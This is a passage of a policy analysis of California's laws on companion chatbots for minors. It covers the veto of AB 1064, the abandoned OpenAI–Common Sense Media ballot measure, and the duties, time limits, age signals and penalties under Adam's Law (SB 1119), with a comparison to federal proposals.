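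Language models make mistakes, which is a bigger problem than any of these examples. A chatbot that responds safely in 99.99% of a million conversations with minors about food, mood or drugs still fails in 100 of them, and an operator that tests its product can foresee that some failures will occur. This is harder to deny because the bill's findings state that safety measures become less effective in long conversations.

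Supporters could answer that courts deal with foreseeability all the time in negligence cases, but negligence law also asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. A driver can foresee that accidents happen without being liable for every one. AB 1064 had no such defence. If a companion chatbot was foreseeably capable of the listed conduct, the operator could not offer it to minors, however careful the operator had been.

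A court might have softened the test by counting only risks that remained substantial after good testing and safeguards, but operators would have had to rely on that reading without knowing whether a court would adopt it. The coalition is therefore largely right about this premise, at least for products that met the definition. Lawmakers could have fixed much of the problem by requiring reasonable measures against the six harms instead.

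### Whether companies would have excluded minors

The bill does not explain how to count violations, but if each minor with access counted as one violation, a company offering a chatbot to 1,000 minors could have faced $25 million in penalties. Lilly predicted that many companies would drop products for children altogether.

The industry's predictions deserve some caution, because they changed little after lawmakers amended the bill. In June, CCIA (2025) warned that operators could not comply without "effectively denying all AI service to children". That warning concerned the rule on harmful emotional attachment. Lawmakers later removed the rule, but the coalition still predicted that minors would lose access to general-purpose AI.

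About two weeks after the veto, Character.AI announced that it would bar minors from open-ended chats. This decision is evidence for both sides. It shows that a company under legal pressure may prefer excluding children to trying to make a companion safe for them. But no law required the company to exclude them, so vetoing AB 1064 did not preserve minors' access to that product either.

Character.AI's main business was companion chatbots, so it is a poor guide to what a general-purpose assistant would do. Meta and OpenAI, which are better guides, both added restrictions for teenagers but kept their general assistants open to them. This suggests that companies can restrict companion features without shutting minors out of AI, although neither company faced AB 1064's penalties, and both might have been more cautious under the bill.

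Newsom's prediction of a total ban therefore looks doubtful. The bill would probably have barred minors from many companion chatbots, but that was close to its purpose. Neither Newsom nor the coalition explained why a company with a general-purpose assistant would give up its teenage users before trying to remove the assistant's memory or emotional questions.

### What minors would have lost

Newsom argued that teenagers need to learn how AI works and how to spot bias and misinformation, and that they can't do so without using it. This is a good argument against banning chatbots from schools but a less persuasive one against AB 1064, because a chatbot can teach pupils about misinformation without remembering private information about them. Bauer-Kahan told Axios that the bill would still have allowed educational tools (*California's next AI chatbots fight*, 2025).

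The coalition warned that students would lose tutors and translation tools. Newsday (2025) reports that the industry also mentioned programs that detect early signs of dyslexia. Most of these tools don't need to ask unprompted emotional questions, so the bill would probably not have covered them, though it is less clear whether it would have covered a tutor that acts like a friend.

Lilly raised a more serious problem. If companies designed their chatbots only for adults, children who got past the age checks would be using products without protections for children. The bill also treated a 17-year-old like a seven-year-old. Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills* (2025) quotes CCIA's Megan Stokes objecting to that definition of a child. In its letter to Newsom, her group pointed out that the Supreme Court had struck down California's ban on selling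 violent video games to minors. Newsom did not mention the First Amendment in his message, but a court challenge was likely.

In his veto message, Newsom overstated how much SB 243 protects minors. He wrote that it requires operators to prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material. The duty is mostly about images, as the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025) correctly described it the same day. Neither Newsom nor the coalition cited evidence comparing the harm of losing access with the harm of continued use, so the claim that minors are better off under SB 243 is the least supported part of the case for the veto.

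### Lobbying on both sides

TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce, CalBroadband and the Civil Justice Association of California also backed the coalition's veto request. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025) counted nearly 70 organisations urging Newsom to sign, including California's pediatricians and the California Catholic Conference. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who would have enforced the bill, also supported it.

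The industry had far more money. The table draws on *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) and on later reporting in the Daily Journal (*Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules*, 2026) and Route Fifty (2026). Lima-Strong reviewed state filings and Meta's archive of political advertisements.

| Organisation | Reported spending | What the sum covers |
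|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $5 million | All its Sacramento lobbying in 2025 |
| Google | More than $3 million | All its Sacramento lobbying in 2025 |
| OpenAI | More than $155,000 | Its California lobbying in 2025 |
| Chamber of Progress | Nearly $200,000 | State lobbying on many bills, January to June 2025 |
| TechNet | Nearly $200,000 | State lobbying on many bills, January to June 2025 |
| TechNet | About $10,000 | Online advertisements specifically against AB 1064 |
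| CCIA | $60,000 | State lobbying on many bills, January to June 2025 |
| American Innovators Network | $40,000 | State lobbying on many bills, January to June 2025 |
| American Innovators Network | Over $50,000 | More than 90 online advertisements, over two dozen of them against AB 1064 |
| Common Sense Media | Over $94,000 | Lobbying on AB 1064 and other bills, January to June 2025 |

The filings rarely show how much an organisation spent on a single bill. Meta and Google both listed AB 1064 among the bills they worked on, and both spent much more in the second half of 2025, but they were also fighting other bills. Google had spent far more in 2024, about $10 million, when it was opposing other AI rules and a bill to fund journalism.

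A widely quoted lobbying figure covers more than AB 1064. Newsday, citing Tech Oversight California, reports that companies spent at least $2.5 million in six months lobbying against the 2025 AI bills. Wu (2025), in *Lawmakers Eye 2026 for AI Data Center Bills*, gives the same total for technology companies' lobbying in Sacramento and describes blocking data-centre rules as one of their biggest wins.

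Bauer-Kahan later said social media companies spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the session's last week. Daily Journal found this hard to verify but thought the broader spending figures supported her point. She also said the spending was why the bill "didn't make it to the governor's desk", but both houses passed it by large majorities and it did reach Newsom.

Some companies also hinted that they might leave the state. *State Yields on AI Laws* (Wong, 2025) reports that activists thought this tactic had worked. The coalition estimated in its letter that moving 2,000 AI jobs out of California would cost the state up to $44 million a year in tax revenue. But moving would not have exempted a company from AB 1064, which covered any operator serving children who live in California.

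### Did lobbying cause the veto?

Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". Some circumstantial evidence supports this. Lima-Strong's *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (2025) points out that Newsom's main argument closely matched the industry's. It also reports, citing two people briefed on the talks, that lawmakers consulted the governor's office on the final amendments to SB 243. Those amendments persuaded CCIA and the Chamber of Progress to back SB 243 as an alternative, which probably made it easier for Newsom to reject the stricter AB 1064.

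The public record supports the claim that lobbying influenced Newsom's choice between the two bills, but it does not show that he would have signed AB 1064 without the lobbying. He may have found the industry's argument convincing, and the problem with the foreseeability test was real. The bill's supporters also had access to him. His wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, had appeared beside Bauer-Kahan that August at an event promoting online safety laws for children, where she called regulation "essential".

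### The technology bills Newsom signed

Newsom's other decisions that autumn also make it hard to argue that he simply did what the industry wanted. He signed four other important technology bills:

- **SB 53** requires developers of the most advanced AI models to be more open about safety and protects employees who report dangers.
- **AB 1043** is the law on age signals from operating systems and app stores.
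- **AB 56**, also by Bauer-Kahan, requires warning labels on social media.
- **AB 316** stops companies from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

NetChoice had asked Newsom to veto AB 56 and AB 1043 in the same letter as AB 1064. CCIA's *California Wraps Up Legislative Session With AI, Chatbot Measures Under Consideration* (2025) criticised SB 53 and AB 56. But the industry was divided over SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, supported it and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. SB 53 was a milder successor to a bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

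The decisions fit a preference for disclosure, warnings and liability over rules about which products a company may offer. SB 53, AB 56 and most of SB 243 require disclosures or warnings, AB 1043 requires companies to share information about users' ages, and AB 316 removes a defence in court. AB 1064 would have kept some products from minors altogether. SB 243 is a partial exception because it also bars operators that have no suicide protocol, but companies know how to meet that condition, unlike AB 1064's test.

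The pattern could also mean that Newsom prefers bills that lawmakers have already softened to reduce industry opposition, and a handful of decisions is too few to tell which explanation is right. Newsom promised to work on a new children's bill in 2026, but Common Sense Media's chief advocacy officer, Danny Weiss, told Axios that the group needed "a better understanding" of the governor's concerns.

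## After the veto: the ballot measure, Adam's Law and proposals in Congress

On 22 October 2025, nine days after the veto, Common Sense Media filed a ballot measure that would have barred minors from some chatbots, according to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative to regulate*. Californians can pass a law by popular vote if its supporters collect enough signatures to put it on the ballot, and the governor cannot veto it.

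OpenAI, whose lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, filed a rival measure. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law and that, under the terms of both measures, the one with more "yes" votes would win. On 9 January 2026 the two sides announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the text and called the measure the most comprehensive effort of its kind in the country. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the campaign.

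### What the joint measure proposed

The Parents & Kids Safe AI Act would have amended the statute that SB 243 created. CalMatters mistakenly described it as a constitutional amendment. The act covered most chatbots open to the public, including general-purpose assistants. It would have required companies to estimate users' ages and apply protective settings when they could not do so. For children, companies would have had to assess risks every year, keep a crisis protocol, pay for independent audits and give parents control over memory and time limits. They would also have had to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human or encouraging a child to rely on it alone for emotional support.

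Only the attorney general could have enforced these duties. The maximum penalty would have been $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for willful misconduct. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reports that the merger dropped the private right of action in Common Sense Media's original measure, a large concession from a group that had wanted families to be able to sue.

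### Opposition and the end of the campaign

Eight child-safety and civil-society groups wrote to legislative leaders on 4 February with a long list of objections. Their best objection was to the definition of "severe harm", which the measure limited to significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026) pointed out that this excluded mental and emotional distress. The required risk assessments used this definition, so a company could have ignored a chatbot's tendency to make children depressed unless physical injury was also foreseeable. But Bennett and colleagues overstated the problem by saying that the entire measure depended on the definition, since separate provisions dealt with eating disorders and emotional dependence.

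The groups also objected that lawmakers would need a two-thirds vote in each house to amend the measure, and that any amendment would have to be consistent with its purposes. This was a serious drawback for a law about products that change every few months. Some of their other objections were weaker. For example, they wrote that a company would have to notify parents only if it was certain that a child "will" suffer severe harm, but the text required notice when there was a "material risk" of such harm.

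The campaign stopped within days. On 12 February, the advocacy groups Encode AI and Fairplay welcomed OpenAI's decision "not to go through with the ill-conceived ballot initiative" (Fairplay, 2026). In their statement, the groups did not say why OpenAI made this decision. Organised opposition probably contributed, and lawmakers soon had their own bills on the same issues.

The better-known open letter came in March, when the campaign had stopped but the ballot committee still existed. It called on OpenAI to withdraw the measure fully. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter, summarised its objections: the measure's protections were too narrow, it limited families' ability to sue, and it let a company facing lawsuits over teenagers' suicides write its own rules. Suspicion of OpenAI's role grew when Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*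 relayed a report that some participants in the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition had not known OpenAI was funding it.

### Adam's Law and the user's age

Padilla carried SB 1119, which became Adam's Law. Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks, who authored AB 1043, carried a parallel bill, AB 2023. Both bills built on the ballot measure's framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026).

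Under the final text of SB 1119, an operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. An operator that protects everyone may relax the default settings only for users it actually knows to be adults. An operator can therefore no longer reduce its duties by not asking about age, as it could under SB 243.

AB 1043 provides the main method of determining age. From January 2027, the person who sets up a phone or computer enters the user's age, and the operating system converts it into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. When someone downloads and launches an app, the developer must request the user's bracket, but does not receive their name or birth date.

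This works less well if a child borrows a parent's phone, because the phone may identify the user as an adult. AB 1043 also doesn't require anyone to verify the age entered at setup. The digital-rights group EFF still expects companies to start checking identity documents or faces, because an operating system provider can be fined up to $7,500 per affected child. Those checks would make the signal more accurate but reduce privacy for adults and children.

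The biggest gap is browser use, because a teenager who opens ChatGPT in a browser never launches an app that could request the signal. Wicks's AB 1856 would originally have extended the system to websites, but EFF reports that lawmakers dropped that plan. Newsom signed the narrower bill on 10 September 2026, the same day as Adam's Law, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026).

When the signal cannot establish a user's age, Adam's Law uses a standard from California's 2024 social media law, which requires the operator to have "reasonably determined" that the user is not a minor. Eichen and Leong say the attorney general's regulations will define how operators can meet that standard. The draft allows facial age estimation, government identification and cryptographic methods that confirm only whether someone is a minor, but it does not let operators rely on asking users their age.

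An operator can also exclude children altogether. It must then determine users' ages and publicly describe how it does so, but it avoids the risk assessments, parental controls and audits. A company that earns little from teenagers therefore has a reason to turn them away, a milder form of the outcome Newsom feared from AB 1064.

### What operators must do for children

Most duties begin on 1 July 2027. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess whether it could foreseeably cause children physical, financial or severe psychological harm, invade their privacy or discriminate against them. It must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. An operator that tests its chatbot only against public benchmarks must explain why it did no other testing.

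The crisis protocol must refer children to a suicide hotline or similar service. If the operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line, or both. If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

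Four default settings apply to children, and only a parent can change them:

- the chatbot does not carry memories from one conversation to the next;
- it sends no push notifications;
- a continuous session lasts no more than one hour;
- the child spends no more than two hours a day with all the operator's companion chatbots combined.

The memory rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. An operator may apparently leave memory on for them if it has effective controls that stop memory from weakening its other safeguards, for example by reinforcing earlier conversations about self-harm. It may also store old conversations for them to resume, as long as it does not use those conversations to build a lasting profile.

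The law also restricts advertising to children and bars operators from selling personal information that they gather from children through the chatbot.

### "Reasonable measures" replaces "not foreseeably capable"

Adam's Law lists 14 kinds of output that operators must take "reasonable measures to prevent". Several closely resemble items on AB 1064's list, including encouraging self-harm, drug use or disordered eating, and discouraging a child from seeking help. Others go further and cover a chatbot expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship.

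Adam's Law uses a very different legal test, though. AB 1064 could have made it illegal to offer a chatbot to minors because of a few foreseeable failures. Adam's Law requires operators to do what they reasonably can to prevent such failures, a standard SB 243 already used for sexual content.

The new test solves the main problem with AB 1064, but it makes cases harder for families to win because they have to show that a company's precautions were inadequate, and the company holds most of the evidence. The risk assessments may help if a family can obtain them in a lawsuit, since they will record which dangers the company knew about.

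| | AB 1064 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Which chatbots it covers | Those with all three companion features | Those that meet SB 243's definition, which turns on what a chatbot can do |
| Main rule | No access for minors if the chatbot is foreseeably capable of listed conduct | Reasonable measures to prevent listed outputs |
| Sexual and romantic content | Erotic or sexually explicit exchanges | Obscene matter, sexual abuse material and simulated romantic interest |
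| Flattery | Putting validation ahead of accuracy or safety | Excessive praise or flattery that is out of proportion to the context |
| Mental health | Therapy without a licensed professional's supervision | Attempts to diagnose or treat, unless the chatbot is a federally regulated medical device |
| Maximum state penalty | $25,000 per violation | $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one |
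| Damages for families | Actual and punitive | Actual, with no mention of punitive |

Lawmakers also left out AB 1064's rule on factual accuracy, so a chatbot can tell a child that Santa Claus is real. The restriction on flattery is easier to apply, although people will disagree about when praise becomes flattery.

### Audits and enforcement

Operators that allow children must have an independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before first releasing a chatbot if that is later, and every two years afterward. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The public sees only a high-level summary. The attorney general receives a more detailed one and can demand the full report for cause, but must keep it confidential.

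Public prosecutors can seek the penalties in the table. If an operator negligently failed to apply the time limits to 1,000 children, and a court counted one violation per child, the maximum penalty would be $5 million. Under AB 1064, penalties for the same number of violations could have reached $25 million.

A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can sue over violations of the rules on the crisis protocol, usage safeguards, default settings, AI notices or listed outputs. Emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress", and financial harm must exceed $1,000. This right to sue does not cover a missing risk assessment or a failure to determine age. The law leaves negligence and other claims intact.

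### The seven-hour day under Adam's Law

The 15-year-old who talked to an assistant for seven hours would reach the session limit after one hour and the daily limit after two. SB 243 sets no time limits.

A parent with a linked account could raise the limits and allow the full seven hours. The daily limit applies to each operator separately, so the teenager could also spend two hours on each of three companies' chatbots and the last hour on a fourth's. If the teenager used a parent's phone that identified the user as an adult, the limits might not apply.

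The one-hour limit may be weaker than it looks, because the law does not define a "continuous usage session". An operator might start counting a new session after a break of a few minutes. The two-hour limit is harder to get around on a single service, and it discourages long sessions far more than a reminder does. It could also cut off a teenager who is in distress or who has used up the time on homework.

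### Six months without SB 243's protections for minors

Adam's Law appears to create a gap in the first half of 2027. It deletes SB 243's duties to known minors without setting a delayed date, so those duties end when the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The duties that replace them do not begin until 1 July.

The statute does not preserve the old duties in the meantime. One section provides that the new chapter does not relieve operators of duties under other laws, but that section cannot preserve a duty that the same bill deletes. Starting in January, operators must either determine users' ages or protect all users, but the protections that the second option refers to are not yet in force.

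SB 243's duties to users of all ages continue. The gap looks like a drafting mistake, and lawmakers could close it with an urgency bill, which takes effect immediately.

### How the bill won support

The deletion answers one objection from the industry group TechNet, that operators would face two sets of rules on reminders to minors and two definitions of sexual content. TechNet also argued that nobody yet had evidence of whether SB 243 was working, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in July 2026. That was true, but waiting for the evidence would have left the law's weak protections for minors in place longer.

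The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition that opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. In April, CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) nevertheless called it "an important step in the right direction" and preferable to a ballot measure. The final text meets many of the coalition's demands:

- **Damages.** The June version allowed punitive damages in suits by prosecutors and families. The final version does not mention them.
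- **Sycophancy.** The coalition called the ban on "excessively sycophantic" responses subjective. Lawmakers replaced it with the rule on praise and flattery, which is shorter but still needs judgment.
- **Risk assessments and audits.** Both were annual in June. Assessments now depend on new releases and substantial changes, and audits normally take place every two years.
- **Privacy.** The coalition argued that the bill effectively banned any use of children's data. The final version permits uses necessary to provide the service, keep users safe or comply with the law.

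Lawmakers did not grant all of the industry's requests. TechNet had called the time limits inappropriate for a 17-year-old using an assistant for schoolwork, but lawmakers kept them. They also kept severe psychological harm in the risk assessments, which the coalition considered nearly impossible to interpret. They changed the default on push notifications from a ban during certain hours to a ban at all times. After June, they also added the restrictions on romantic interest and emotional reliance, which respond to requests from children's advocates and a teachers' union.

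OpenAI backed the final bill in a letter to Newsom on 28 August, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), praising it for combining strong protections with continued access for teenagers. The company wrote that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT turn to it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. This does not show how many also confide in it. OpenAI also hoped for later improvements to "key provisions". Memory may be one of these, since the company called it "integral" to a safe experience and the law turns it off by default for children under 16.

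The Assembly passed the bill 64–4 on 31 August, and the Senate approved the amended version 39–0 the same day. Newsom signed it on 10 September, keeping the promise in his veto message to work on a new bill.

A First Amendment challenge remains possible. Committee staff argued that the Constitution allows California to regulate an AI system operating on its own, and cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that protection may weaken as technology separates an output from human expression. Barrett wrote only for herself, so her reasoning does not bind lower courts. The time limits may also be vulnerable because they restrict what children can read and ask.

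### Bans in New York and Congress

Some advocates still preferred AB 1064's approach. Parent Collective and the Children's Advocacy Institute wanted SB 1119 to adopt parts of New York's S 9051, which builds on AB 1064's language. In July 2026, the California committee described S 9051 as "recently passed", which may mean only that the legislature had passed it, not that the governor had signed it.

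The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would bar companies nationwide from giving minors access to AI companions. As introduced, it defines an AI companion as a chatbot that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, companionship, emotional interaction or therapy. Companies would have to verify the age of every chatbot user, and a typed birth date would not be enough. Civil penalties could reach $100,000 per violation, as could criminal fines for knowingly or recklessly offering chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide.

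The GUARD Act would not require anyone to predict what a chatbot might do, which was the hardest question under AB 1064. It is also stricter, since it would bar minors from using even a companion with an excellent safety record, and a parent could not consent to its use. A 15-year-old could not use a Character.AI companion at all. Access to ChatGPT would depend on whether its design "facilitates" emotional interaction, so the bill would reopen the argument over general-purpose assistants.

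Two other bills are less restrictive. Senator Jon Husted's September 2025 CHAT Act would let minors use companion chatbots with a parent's consent, but would require age verification and block sexually explicit chatbots. The SAFE BOTS Act, which Representatives Erin Houchin and Jake Auchincloss introduced that December, is closer to SB 243. It would require chatbots to tell minors that they are AI, provide crisis resources and advise a break after three hours. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its two-year term ends, will lapse.

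### Federal preemption

The SAFE BOTS Act would add federal protections but could weaken California's. As introduced, it would preempt, or override, state laws on the matters it covers. California's AI notices and break reminders would be most at risk. The one-hour and two-hour limits might survive if a court found that advising a break is a different matter from ending a session, but companies would have a good argument that both concern prolonged use.

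President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so California's laws stay in force unless Congress or a court overrides them. The order exempts child-safety protections from the proposed federal override, which should favour Adam's Law, but not from the task force's lawsuits.
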